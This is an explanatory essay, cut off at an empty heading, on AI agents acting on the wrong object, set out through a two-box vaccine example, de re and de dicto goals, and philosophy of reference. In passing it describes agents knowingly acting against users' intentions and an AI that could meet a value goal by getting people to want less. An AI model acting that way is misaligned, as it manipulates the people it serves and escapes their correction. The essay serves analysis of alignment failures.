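# Referential error: when an AI agent acts on the wrong object

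## What it is to act on the wrong object

An agent makes a referential error when it acts on the wrong object, believing it to be the right one. The agent has the right goals and knows the relevant facts, but it has mixed up two things. For example, a traveller might take a stranger's black suitcase off the carousel by mistake, or a software assistant might send a contract to the wrong one of two people called Alex. No settled literature uses the term "referential error". Philosophers of language study the problem under the headings of reference (the relation between a word or thought and the thing it stands for) and mistaken identity. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, encounter it when they ask what a system's goals are about. Engineers who build software agents have recently begun to count such errors.

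An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve some end, such as a person, a robot, or a program that books flights. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Its goal is the state of affairs it tries to bring about, and its beliefs are what it takes to be true. Goals and beliefs have to be about something. When a robot stores the note "box A holds the spoiled batch", "box A" is a label, the box it stands for is its referent, and the link from the label to the box is a binding. Phrases in an instruction need bindings too. To carry out "email Alex", an agent has to choose one address.

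### Two boxes of vaccine

A laboratory tells a robot to destroy a spoiled batch of vaccine. The batch is in box A. Box B, next to it, looks exactly the same but holds good vaccine. Destroying the spoiled batch is worth 10 points, destroying the good one is worth −100, and asking a person first is worth −1.

Suppose the robot faces one of the boxes and gives probability *p* to its being box A. If it destroys the box at once, it can expect

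10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100.

If the robot asks, and the answer reliably settles which box is which, it destroys the right one and ends with 10 − 1 = 9. Acting at once is better only when 110*p* − 100 is more than 9, which requires *p* above 109/110, or about 99.1 per cent. A robot that is 95 per cent sure should still ask, because crushing the box is worth 4.5 on average and asking is worth 9. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) describes a well-meaning assistant as making this kind of estimate, based on how much the decision matters, how sure the assistant is, and how annoying the question would be. This calculation helps only if the robot suspects it might have the wrong box. A robot that has mistaken B for A and has no doubt about it puts *p* close to 1 and does not ask.

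The robot can lose box B through an error at any of four steps: taking in an aim, working out which batch is spoiled, identifying which object in front of it is the box it has in mind, and moving its arm. If the laboratory gave it the aim of destroying all vaccine, the goal is wrong, and the robot crushes both boxes, for a total of −90. If the aim is right but the robot misreads a test and concludes that the batch in B is the spoiled one, it knows which box is which but has a false belief about what is in them. In a referential error, the robot reads the test correctly and believes that the spoiled batch is in box A, but it mistakes box B for box A, perhaps because it turned away to fetch a tool and turned back to the wrong box. In an execution error, the robot has everything right until its arm slips and crushes B.

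Three questions, put to the robot just before it moves, are enough to tell these cases apart.

| Failure | "What are you trying to destroy?" | "Which box holds the spoiled batch?" | "Point to box A." |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | the spoiled batch | box B | points to A |
| Wrong goal | all the vaccine | box A | points to A |
| Referential error | the spoiled batch | box A | points to B |
| Execution error | the spoiled batch | box A | points to A |

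A robot whose arm is about to slip gives the same answers as one that is about to succeed. When a robot is making a referential error, both of its verbal answers are correct, and the error shows only when it has to point to the object.

Someone who arrives afterwards and finds box B in pieces has much less evidence. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that harmful outcomes alone cannot establish that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Errors can also lead to a good outcome by luck. If a robot mistakes B for A, reaches for B and slips onto A, it earns the full 10 despite making two errors.

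### A provisional definition

Write *b*(ℓ) for the object to which the agent's binding sends a label ℓ, and *b*\*(ℓ) for the object that the principal means by it. An agent makes a referential error when it acts on *b*(ℓ) because of that binding, and

*b*(ℓ) ≠ *b*\*(ℓ),

while its goal, and all its other beliefs that matter to the task, are as they should be. In the laboratory ℓ is the label "box A", *b*\*(ℓ) is the box with the spoiled batch in it, and *b*(ℓ) is the box next to it. The robot that misread the test has correct bindings throughout, and what it has wrong is the belief "the spoiled batch is in box B". When the arm slips, *b* and *b*\* agree, and the blow lands on something that neither the robot nor the laboratory was aiming at.

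The nearest model for this comes from engineering. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, study language-model agents that operate tools such as email and calendars. They write *t* for the tool an agent selects and *t*\* for the correct one, *ê* for the entity it selects (a person, a file, a meeting) and *e*\* for the intended one. An entity binding failure is then any action with

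*t* = *t*\* and *ê* ≠ *e*\*.

A binding failure occurs when an agent applies the right tool to the wrong object, such as moving the wrong meeting. Deleting a meeting instead of moving it is a wrong-tool failure. When an instruction mentions several things, as in "send Alex the latest launch document", getting any one of them wrong is enough to cause a binding failure. The distinction matters in practice because agents that had to act immediately acted on the wrong entity in about a quarter of runs but never chose the wrong tool.

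However, their formula has no term for the agent's beliefs or goal. The robot that misread the test also selects box B and performs the right operation, destruction, so the formula groups it with the robot that mistook B for A. (It excludes the slip, because there the robot selected box A.) This is sensible for scoring a log of actions, since a log shows what the agent selected but often not why. A definition meant to pick out one kind of failure has to include the reason for the selection, which the clause about goals and other beliefs covers.

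The intended object, *b*\*, also needs careful definition. Großmann points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that people easily reconstruct intentions once they know how things turned out. If nobody fixes *b*\* before the robot moves, an owner who would regret losing any box can say afterwards that they meant a different one. Großmann therefore proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance, as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Sometimes no such target exists. Suresh Babu and Indukuri include tasks in which several candidates fit the instruction equally well and nothing in the environment shows which one is meant. They count every concrete action in these tasks as unsafe, because the agent has guessed at something the user never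 specified. The agent has done something wrong, but it would be odd to say that it mistook one object for another, since the instruction didn't specify either.

Even with *b*\*, the definition is provisional. It faces three challenges, each of which, if correct, would place referential error within a neighbouring category rather than leave it as a separate kind.

One objection is that the error is really a false belief. The robot falsely believes "this is box A". Philosophers call a belief that one thing is the same as another an identity belief. The definition refers to the agent's *other* beliefs, which more or less implies that the binding is a belief too. It is also hard to describe a case in which only the binding is wrong. The robot that turned back to the wrong box presumably also has a false belief about where box A is.

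Another objection is that the mix-up is a failure of execution. The robot had the right target in mind but hit something else, like an archer who misses. On this view, recognising the target is one of the skills needed to hit it.

The remaining challenge is that the error is really a wrong goal. What a goal is about depends on what the agent's labels stand for. If the robot's inner label "box A" stands for box B, then a robot that aims to destroy "box A" aims to destroy box B, and the laboratory has built a machine with a bad goal. This sounds strained for a robot that turned round too quickly, but less so for a system that acquired its labels in training and has never applied them to the right thing.

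### Why the classification matters

If the robot misread the test, the laboratory needs a better test or a robot that reads tests better. If the aim was wrong, somebody has to write or train a different one, and more knowledge may do harm, since a robot that aims to destroy all vaccine can use it to find more vaccine. If the arm slipped, a mechanic has to fix it. None of these remedies helps a robot that mistook B for A, which needs a barcode on the box and a camera that can read it, or some way to keep track of a box while it looks elsewhere.

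The question that costs 1 helps only if it checks which box the robot is about to crush. If the robot asks "Which batch is spoiled?", it hears "the one in box A", which it already believed, and still crushes B. If it points its arm at the box and asks "Is this box A?", it learns that it has the wrong box and doesn't destroy the vaccine.

Existing schemes tend to lump these remedies together. *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) divides the errors of an artificial moral agent into Mistakes of Intention, which concern its goals and the limits on its conduct, and Instrumental Mistakes, which concern its facts and beliefs. It proposes explicit moral reasoning for the former and mentions better sensors, effectors and common sense for the latter. It has no separate category for mistaken identification, which presumably falls among the Instrumental Mistakes,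 as would the slip of the arm. The paper also suggests that researchers who want to study moral reasoning by itself could eliminate Instrumental Mistakes by hardcoding the agent's understanding of the world. The two-box example suggests this is harder than it sounds. A robot hardcoded with "the spoiled batch is in box A" can still crush box B. Designers would also have to supply the binding, and a correct binding becomes wrong once somebody rearranges the shelf.

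Much the same is true of the remedies that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists for "mistakes", meaning harms that an AI system causes without knowing it. The paper recommends more capable systems, keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes, deployment in careful stages, and "shields", which verify that an action is safe before the system carries it out. A shield that only compares the command "destroy box A" with a list of approved targets will let the command through even if a different box is under the arm, so the shield also has to check which box is there.

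Repeating a task gives limited evidence about why an agent failed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes failures dominated by bias, in which a model consistently pursues the wrong objective, from failures dominated by variance, which are inconsistent and resemble industrial accidents. Running the model again often fixes the inconsistent failures. Referential errors could be of either kind. A robot that chooses between identical boxes roughly at random will sometimes choose correctly on a second try. But a robot that has stored box B under the label "box A" will go for box B every time, and its behavior will look the same as that of a robot whose goal is to destroy box B.

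### How definitions of misalignment classify the case

Whether the robot that took B for A counts as misaligned depends heavily on the definition. Under definitions based on goals, it generally does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and this robot has the goal the laboratory gave it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a similar definition from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who consider goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. The robot is most clearly not misaligned under Christiano's definition, by which an AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano is describing motives, not knowledge or ability, and says explicitly that an aligned assistant may misunderstand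 an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect.

Definitions based on behaviour can give the opposite answer. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish several ideals that are all called alignment. Under the ideal they call Task Reliability, a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible in at least one respect. Crushing the wrong box falls short, and so does a slip of the arm. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The robot was optimising for the removal of spoiled vaccine, so it is not misaligned in this sense. Jha and colleagues also separate harms that come from incompetence from harms that come from misdirected competence. The robot is hard to place here because it is incompetent at telling boxes apart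 but quite competent at destroying them, and a weaker robot would have been less likely to destroy box B.

Shah and colleagues use misalignment to mean that a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, but they understand "knowing" very broadly. Behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic* reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is any factor present in the system or its training, even one that the system could not put into words and that researchers could recover only by training a probe on its internal activations. *Extrinsic* reasons lie in surroundings about which the system had no information. Their example is an AI that tells a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral. A robot that crushes the wrong box could do so for either kind of reason. If a technician swapped two indistinguishable boxes while the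 robot was switched off, the reason is extrinsic and the robot made a mistake. If the spoiled box always stood on the left in training and the robot learned to go left, the reason is intrinsic and the behaviour counts as misaligned, although the robot never meant anyone harm.

What an agent knew also affects which incidents people record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (METR, 2026) catalogues 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and scores each partly by how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its task. A case in which an agent deleted the wrong file by honest mistake would not qualify, so the catalogue doesn't show how common such errors are.

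The hardest definition to apply, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. The robot's behaviour was certainly unintended, but whether its objective was at fault depends on what the objective was. If the objective was to destroy whichever batch is spoiled, nothing was wrong with it. If the objective had become "destroy *that* box", with box B in view, by the time the arm moved, it was aimed at the good vaccine.

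## Goals about one particular thing and goals about whatever fits a description

The instruction "destroy the spoiled batch" can leave a robot with either of two goals. It may aim to destroy the particular batch the laboratory had in mind, or whichever batch is spoiled when it acts. Philosophers call a goal about one particular thing, however anyone describes it, *de re* (Latin for "about the thing"). They call a goal about whatever fits a description *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Both goals lead to the same act as long as nothing on the shelf changes, so a laboratory can't tell which goal its robot has by testing it on an undisturbed shelf.

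### A sloop and relief from slooplessness

The modern discussion begins with W. V. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). Someone says "I want a sloop", a sloop being a small sailing boat. He may have seen a certain sloop in the harbour and want that one. Or he may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. In logical notation, ∃*x* means "there is something, *x*, such that", and the two wishes differ in where this phrase stands:

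De re: ∃*x* (*x* is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have *x*)

De dicto: I wish that ∃*x* (*x* is a sloop ∧ I have *x*)

The de re line means "there is a sloop that I wish I had", and the de dicto line means "I wish it were the case that I had some sloop or other". The phrase "there is" is a quantifier, and the part of the sentence it governs is its scope. In the de re line the scope includes the wish, while in the de dicto line the quantifier is inside the wish, so the wish is not about any actual boat.

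The same distinction applies to other attitudes. If Ernest is hunting lions de re, he is after a particular lion, perhaps one that escaped from a circus. Witold may wish for a president because he has a candidate in mind, or because he would like his country to have that form of government. Most people believe that there are spies, but very few suspect a particular person. English usually leaves listeners to infer which meaning is intended, but Quine points out that Spanish marks the difference in the verb. *Un perro que habla* is a certain dog that talks, and *un perro que hable* is any dog that does.

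For goals, the distinction is clearest in what would count as success. Let *o* be the batch the laboratory had in mind. A de re goal about *o* succeeds in a situation exactly when the robot destroys *o* there, whether or not *o* is spoiled. The de dicto goal succeeds exactly when

∃*x* (*x* is spoiled ∧ the robot destroys *x*)

is true in that situation, whichever batch makes it true. This condition has a loophole. A robot that ruins good vaccine and then crushes it has also destroyed something spoiled. Rewording the goal as "leave no spoiled batch intact" removes that incentive, but the robot could still satisfy it by getting somebody to relax the standard for what counts as spoiled. An agent can meet a de dicto goal by changing what fits the description, which is no help at all with a de re goal.

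Quine distrusted the de re formula as it stands because of this case. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and is sure that this man is not a spy. They are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy seems to depend on how one describes Ortcutt, yet a de re belief is supposed to hold under any description. Quine therefore treated de re belief as a relation between three things: Ralph, the man, and the attribute of being a spy. Ralph then believes spyhood of Ortcutt and also believes non-spyhood of Ortcutt, without believing the contradiction that someone is both. Suppose Ralph sets out to report the man in the hat and protect the man from the beach. He then has two de re goals about one person and cannot achieve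 both, and thinking harder about either goal won't reveal the conflict.

Philosophers still disagree somewhat about exactly what the distinction is. Cohen (2008) observes that Quine attributed the ambiguity to two senses of verbs like "want", although Quine's formulas look like a plain difference in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* separates three conceptions, two about sentences and one that is more metaphysical. The test of success used here is closest to the metaphysical one, since it concerns which object a goal depends on.

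### What it takes to have a particular thing in mind

Having a description that happens to fit someone can't be enough for a de re attitude. If Ralph thinks that there are spies and that no two are the same height, he can conclude that the shortest spy is a spy without suspecting anyone in particular. In *Quantifying In* (1968), David Kaplan counts descriptions as names and sets three conditions that a name must meet to represent a person to Ralph. The name must denote the person, be a name *of* that person for Ralph, and be sufficiently vivid.

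Kaplan explains "of" by comparison with pictures, where causal history determines who a picture is of. A photograph of one twin looks like both, but it is of the twin who stood in front of the camera. A police artist who works from witnesses' reports draws a picture of the criminal, even if it looks nothing like him. A careful drawing of Santa Claus based on a poem is of nobody, even if many people dress up to match it. Similarly, the shortest spy played no part in how Ralph came by the phrase "the shortest spy", so the phrase describes him but isn't a name of him. For the same reason, announcing that the first child born in the twenty-second century will be called "Newman 1" doesn't put anyone in a position to have beliefs about that child.

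Kaplan's vividness condition addresses a different case, in which Holmes examines a body and thinks about "the murderer". The phrase fits the murderer and traces back to him through the wound he caused, but Holmes does not yet have anyone in mind. Kaplan writes that saying there is someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer "should presage an arrest and not the mere certification of homicide". As evidence accumulates, the description may become detailed enough for Holmes to have a particular person in mind. Kaplan allows that vividness comes in degrees and depends partly on one's interests, so his account draws no sharp line.

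A robot whose camera has recorded box A, with its position and its scratches, plausibly meets all three conditions. A robot that has only read "the spoiled batch" on a work order has little more than a phrase that fits the batch. Kaplan does not require Ralph to always be able to recognise the person, because people lose sight of even their close friends and sometimes fail to recognise themselves in old photographs. So a robot can have a de re goal about box A and still reach for box B.

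A name can also trace back to two people, as when Fred introduces a man called Wyman to Ralph as "Ortcutt", and the name Ralph learns comes from both Wyman and the real Ortcutt. Kaplan compares this to a composite photograph with one man's head on another's body, though what Ralph sees of Wyman may count for more than what he got from Fred with the name. A customer record that merges two people's details has much the same problem.

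Kaplan later changed his approach. According to Salmon's *Three Perspectives on Quantifying In*, Kaplan's essay "Opacity" supersedes this one and reflects the theory of direct reference, which ties a name to its object without a description in between. Philosophers still dispute whether thinking about a particular thing requires some contact with it. Openshaw defends such a requirement in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* against the argument that ordinary reports of people's attitudes rule it out.

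### When somebody moves the batch

In the two-box example, after the laboratory has given its instruction, a technician moves the spoiled batch from A to B and puts the good vaccine in A. The robot observes this and correctly tracks where everything is.

| Robot's goal | What it recommends | What it counts as success | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| De re, about box A | crush A | box A is in pieces, whatever was in it | −100 |
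| De re, about the batch | crush B | those same vials are gone, spoiled or not | 10 |
| De dicto, about whatever is spoiled | crush B | the robot has destroyed a batch that was spoiled when it acted | 10 |

A robot with the goal about box A destroys the good vaccine without being mistaken about anything. It knows what is in the box, it can point to the box, and its arm doesn't slip. Its label "box A" stands for box A, so this is not a referential error. Somebody attached the goal to a container when the laboratory cared about the contents. If the robot had missed the swap, it would have gone to box A under any of the three goals, but the result would have satisfied only the goal about the box.

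Suppose a second test shows that the laboratory mixed up the batches: the condemned vials, now in B, are sound, and the others, now in A, are spoiled. A robot with the de re goal about the batch still crushes B, destroying vaccine it knows to be good. A robot with the de dicto goal crushes A. So does a robot with the de re goal about box A, which this time earns 10 points by luck.

None of this makes de dicto goals better in general, because they require the robot to judge what is spoiled. Suppose the laboratory was right about box A when it gave the order. Let *q* be the probability that somebody has swapped the contents since, and let *e* be the probability that the robot's own test picks the wrong batch. On average, a robot that simply crushes box A scores

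10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*,

and a robot that crushes whatever its test condemns scores 10 − 110*e*. The de dicto goal does better exactly when *e* is smaller than *q*. A goal about the box relies on what the laboratory knew when it spoke, and a goal about the description relies on what the robot can find out now. On a locked shelf with an unreliable test, the laboratory should name the box.

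### A description that fits the wrong box

Principals also describe things wrongly. Keith Donnellan, in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), argued that a definite description (a phrase such as "the book on the table") has two uses. In the *referential* use, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to help the listener find it. If somebody says "Bring me the book on the table" and the book they have in mind is in fact beside the table, the listener can bring it, ask "Is this the one you meant?" and be right. In the *attributive* use, the speaker means whatever fits the description. For example, the speaker may have just heard that someone has put a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should go. If there is no book on the table, the listener can't obey, because the speaker had no other book in mind.

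A speaker who believes that a particular person fits a description can use it to talk about that person or about whoever fits it. Suppose Jones is on trial for Smith's murder, and someone convinced of his guilt says "Smith's murderer is insane". If they say it because of Jones's odd behaviour in the dock, the remark is about Jones, whether or not he is guilty. If they say it because the killing was brutal, the remark is about whoever murdered Smith, and it can still be right if that was someone other than Jones.

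The distinction between these two uses is different from the de re/de dicto distinction, which depends on whether a quantifier falls inside or outside the scope of a verb like "wants" or "believes." "Smith's murderer is insane" has no such verb, but a speaker can still use it in either way.

The description in an instruction can fit the wrong object. A technician looks at box A, which has a red folder lying on top, and tells the robot, "Destroy the box with the red lid." The lid of A, hidden under the folder, is white, while box B has a red lid. If she is using the description referentially, she has asked the robot to destroy A. If she is reading out a rule that every red-lidded box must be destroyed, she means B, whether or not she realises it.

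Saul Kripke replied to Donnellan in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). He separates what a speaker means from what the speaker's words mean, a distinction he takes from Paul Grice. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* give the example of someone who says that the police are around the corner and means "let's get out of here", which the words themselves don't mean. Kripke applies the distinction to reference with a case in which two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. One asks "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers "Raking the leaves." They are talking about Smith, so Smith is the speaker's referent. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, its semantic referent, and nobody would conclude that it has a second meaning. On this view, "the box with the red lid" refers to B, even though the technician used it to refer to A.

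Kripke argues that when English speakers misdescribe something and are still understood, this is no evidence that English descriptions have an extra, referential meaning. The same thing would happen in a community whose language followed Bertrand Russell's theory by stipulation, so that "the F is G" was true only if exactly one thing was F and that thing was G. Kripke claims only that Donnellan's considerations do not by themselves refute Russell. He suspects that Russell's theory does fail, but because phrases like "the table" don't contain enough to single out one table.

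Donnellan and Kripke could agree on which box the technician wants gone, but they would disagree about a robot that crushes B, since for Kripke that robot did exactly what the words meant. The provisional definition of referential error is based on the object the *principal* means, which is speaker's reference, so the robot's choice of B counts as an error even though it read the sentence correctly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly distinguishes an AI that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends. He finds fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that AI should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way, but warns that grasping intentions may require a complete model of human language and interaction. Better grammar alone won't be enough, because Donnellan thought that the sentence was ambiguous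 in neither structure nor meaning, and that only the speaker's intentions decided between the uses.

A robot cannot directly observe those intentions. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that hearers are always concerned with the speaker's referent, either as the speaker presents it or, when the two conflict, as the hearer perceives it. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds a public referent, which is the object the speaker meant according to the cues available at the time. If the robot can see the technician looking at box A with the folder on it, the cues indicate A. If the order arrives as a text message, the only cue is the colour of the lid, which indicates B. The vaccine is lost either way, but the robot that had only the text is much harder to fault.

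Some instructions are unclear because of scope, even when every word in them is accurate. "Archive the manager's emails from 2019" may concern the present manager or whoever was manager in 2019. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could resolve such ambiguities. One example is "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German," which concerns Benedict, the pope in 2010, if read de dicto, and Francis, the pope at the time of writing, if read de re. Since people don't change their native language, only the de dicto reading can be true. The paper used 500 test cases built from the database Wikidata, with every fact a model needed included in the prompt.

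GPT-4 did best, with 83.2 per cent correct when it reasoned step by step, but almost all its errors were on de re cases. It identified 99 per cent of the de dicto cases and 67 per cent of the de re ones. When it had to answer before reasoning, it identified only 20 per cent of the de re cases. It often rejected a de re reading because the person had not held the office at the earlier date, which a de re reading doesn't require. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these scores are no guide to what current systems can do. It is still worth checking any agent with permission to delete things for a bias towards one reading, because that bias would produce the same wrong choice every time.

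### Wanting to do what is right

The distinction is also used in ethics. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith asked how moral judgements could be beliefs and also move people to act. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) restates the puzzle as three claims that seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts; someone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it; and motivation requires a desire as well as a belief. *Externalists* weaken the second claim, holding that a moral judgement motivates only people who have some further desire, such as the desire to be moral.

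Smith's argument against externalists starts from the fact that good and strong-willed people reliably change their motives when they change their moral judgements. In his example, as summarised in *Moral motivation from fetishism?* (Bjornes 2017), a man intends to vote for one party until a friend argues him out of his most fundamental values, and he then decides to vote for another. His old values can't explain the new motive, because he has given them up. According to Smith, the externalist has to say that the man had a standing desire to do whatever is right, read de dicto, and that he supports the new party as a way of doing it. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their children. In his view, someone who cares about these things only because they are right has made a fetish of rightness.

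David Copp replied in 1995 that a good person may have both kinds of motive, a direct concern for her children and a general desire to do right. Hallvard Lillehammer (1997) pointed out that direct concern sometimes fails or favors the wrong act, and that a desire to do right then keeps a person decent. A related reply is that someone who doesn't yet know which option is right can't be moved by whatever makes it right, and so needs some other reason to find out. The robot that tests the batches before crushing one is in the same position.

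In *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, Howard argues that both sides have overlooked a reading that the linguist Janet Fodor identified. Suppose Mia wants to buy a coat from the rack by the door, and the coats on that rack happen to be last year's stock. In a sense, she wants to buy one of last year's coats, but she has no particular coat in mind and isn't thinking of them as last year's. Likewise, when helping a person in need is right, someone may want to help without having a particular act in mind or thinking of it as right. Whether a goal is about one particular thing is therefore a separate question from whether the agent thinks of the goal's object under a given description.

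Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that the charge of fetishism has become popular in a neighbouring debate, about whether an act earns moral credit when the agent does it because it is right or when she does it because of the features that make it right. Bosco (2025) questions whether the charge damages externalism as Smith intended. The charge seems strongest against a person who cares only about rightness. Such a person is also more likely to act badly if a bad moral theory persuades her, because she has no separate affection for anyone to hold her back.

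### Promoting what people value

"Promote what people value" can give an AI system either kind of goal. Let *v* range over the things people might value, such as health, friendship or fame, and read ∀*v* as "for every *v*":

De dicto: the AI wants that ∀*v* (if people value *v*, the AI promotes *v*)

De re: ∀*v* (if people value *v* now, the AI wants to promote *v*)

An AI with the de dicto goal follows people's values wherever they go. An AI with the de re goals has a fixed list, and goes on promoting what is on it even if everyone stops caring. ("People" is open to the same question, since it may mean those alive today or whoever is alive later, much as loyalty to "the director" may follow a person or an office.)

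The best reason for an AI to follow people's values as they change, rather than a fixed list of their present values, is that the present ones contain mistakes. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and want less than they otherwise would. An AI fixed on what such people want today would keep acting on those wants even if they later wanted more. Whoever writes the list will also get parts of it wrong. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that follows people's values as they change can at least take their objections into account.

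One argument for fixing an AI's goal to people's current values is that a de dicto goal has a loophole. If an AI aims for people to get whatever they value, it can succeed by giving them more or by getting them to value what is easy to supply. Sen observed that people who have learned to expect little are easy to satisfy, and an AI with this goal could teach them to expect little. A second argument is that people's own attitudes can be de re. Parents who want their children to be safe generally want that whether or not people in fifty years still value children's safety. An AI that stops protecting the children when opinion changes has not promoted what the parents cared about.

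Adding a date to the description removes part of this conflict. An AI could aim at "whatever people value in 2026" without knowing in advance what that is. It would still have to investigate and accept correction, and it would gain nothing by changing what people value later. But it would also ignore everything they learn after 2026.

Another option is to filter the values. Gabriel considers an AI that does what its user would want if rational and informed. This removes errors caused by ignorance, but he notes that, on David Hume's view of reason, a rational and fully informed person could still want to harm himself or others. Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, partly because they can let people direct the AI while limiting what it may do. His example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. In this report's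 terms, the AI would follow people's values de dicto within limits that it holds de re, such as not damaging anyone's health. If it badly misjudged what people value, the limits would reduce the damage. Somebody still has to choose the limits, and Gabriel thinks the central task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

Much of the disagreement is about which changes in values an AI should follow. People may give up a prejudice because they heard a good argument against it, or stop wanting company because a machine has made them used to being alone. An AI with the de dicto goal follows both changes, while an AI with the fixed list follows neither. To follow the first change but not the second, an AI would need a goal that takes account of how people changed their minds.

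## Whether acting on the wrong object is only a false belief

A robot that crushes box B in mistake for box A seems to believe something false, namely that the box in front of it is box A. If so, a referential error may be nothing more than an ordinary mistake of fact. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The robot took B for A.
2. To take B for A is to believe that B is A.
3. The belief that B is A is false.

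It follows that the robot did not have correct beliefs. Being right about the vaccine doesn't change this, because a belief about which box is which is still a belief. Anyone who thinks referential error is a distinct kind of failure must either reject a premise or accept the conclusion and explain why the category is worth keeping.

### Evidence pinned on the wrong thing

To take B for A, a robot must already have A in mind, but not every mistake about an object requires this. James Pryor distinguished two kinds of misidentification in 1999, and *Immunity to wh-misidentification* (McGlynn, 2020) explains both using Pryor's examples.

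In *de re misidentification*, a person knows something about one thing and mistakes that thing for another. Someone sees that a man in a blue coat is carrying a gun, wrongly thinks that the man is Sam, and concludes that Sam is carrying a gun. The conclusion rests on a false identity belief:

This man is carrying a gun.
This man is Sam.
So Sam is carrying a gun.

The robot that turned back to the wrong box reasons in much the same way. It knows that box A holds the spoiled batch, thinks "this is box A", and concludes that this box holds the spoiled batch.

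A wrong description can look like referential error even when the speaker has the right object in mind. Crispin Wright, in *Reflections on François Recanati's 'Immunity to error through misidentification'*, imagines seeing a woman in an extraordinary hat across a park. If he calls her "the woman walking a greyhound" and the dog is a Weimaraner, he has described her wrongly, but his thought about her hat is still true. But if he calls her "my Aunt Lillian" and she is a stranger, he has said something false about his aunt.

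In *which-object misidentification*, a person has evidence that something has a property and attributes that property to the wrong thing. Pryor's example is someone who smells skunk in the garden, sees several animals there, and decides that the smallest one is a skunk. There are skunks in the garden, but the small animal isn't one of them. A smell alone doesn't let anyone think about a particular skunk, so this person didn't start with a belief about one and then mistake the small animal for it. A robot makes the same mistake if its sensor detects a leak somewhere on the shelf and it picks the wrong box as the source.

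Annalisa Coliva argues that which-object misidentification is spurious. On her analysis, the person in the garden has a false identity belief, "this animal is the animal responsible for the smell", so the case has the same structure as the one about Sam. Wright replies with the case of a walker lost in the desert who finds footprints, takes them for his own, and concludes that he is going round in circles. On Coliva's analysis, the walker would start from the thought that whoever made these footprints has passed this way, which is close to a tautology and so a poor account of his reasons. Coliva answers that the walker starts by seeing that the footprints go round in circles. McGlynn finds this order unnatural. He thinks the walker more plausibly infers first that the footprints are his, as the best explanation of what he sees, and only then realises that he is going in circles. McGlynn's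 other objection looks stronger. There are several skunks in Pryor's garden, and nothing suggests that only one of them smells, so there is no reason to think the person has a belief about *the* animal responsible.

Joel Smith reached a conclusion like Coliva's by a different argument. He argues that if part of a person's evidence still supports "something is F" after the rest has been discredited, the original judgement must have combined a belief about a particular thing with an identity belief. McGlynn replies that part of the evidence can survive in this way even if the person never relied on an identity belief. On Pryor's view, for example, memory gives people two pieces of information: that someone did a certain thing, and that they were the one who did it. They can lose the second and keep the first.

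Others accept the category but dispute the example. Recanati (2012), in *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, points out that the smell comes from an actual skunk, so the evidence concerns that skunk whether or not anyone is thinking about it. He prefers the example of someone who knows that a lottery's winner will go to Tahiti, wrongly expects a friend to win, and concludes that the friend will go. Here the evidence doesn't come from any particular winner. Palmira, in *Arithmetic Judgements, First-Person Judgements and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, finds Coliva's analysis of the skunk plausible but still counts both kinds of case as misidentification. In both, people can learn that they picked the wrong thing and still have good reason to believe that something fits. Someone who learns that they mistook a green coat for a yellow one is left with no reason to think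 that anyone is wearing yellow.

McGlynn probably has the better of this dispute, but that does little to make referential error a separate kind. The robot that settles on the wrong box may not believe that B is A, but it does believe that B is leaking, and that is false. If someone asks it which box holds the spoiled batch, it will name B, just as the robot that misread the test would. (One could also treat "the leaking box" as a label with a wrong binding. When a label is a description, though, a wrong binding simply is a false belief about what fits the description.)

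### One label for two things

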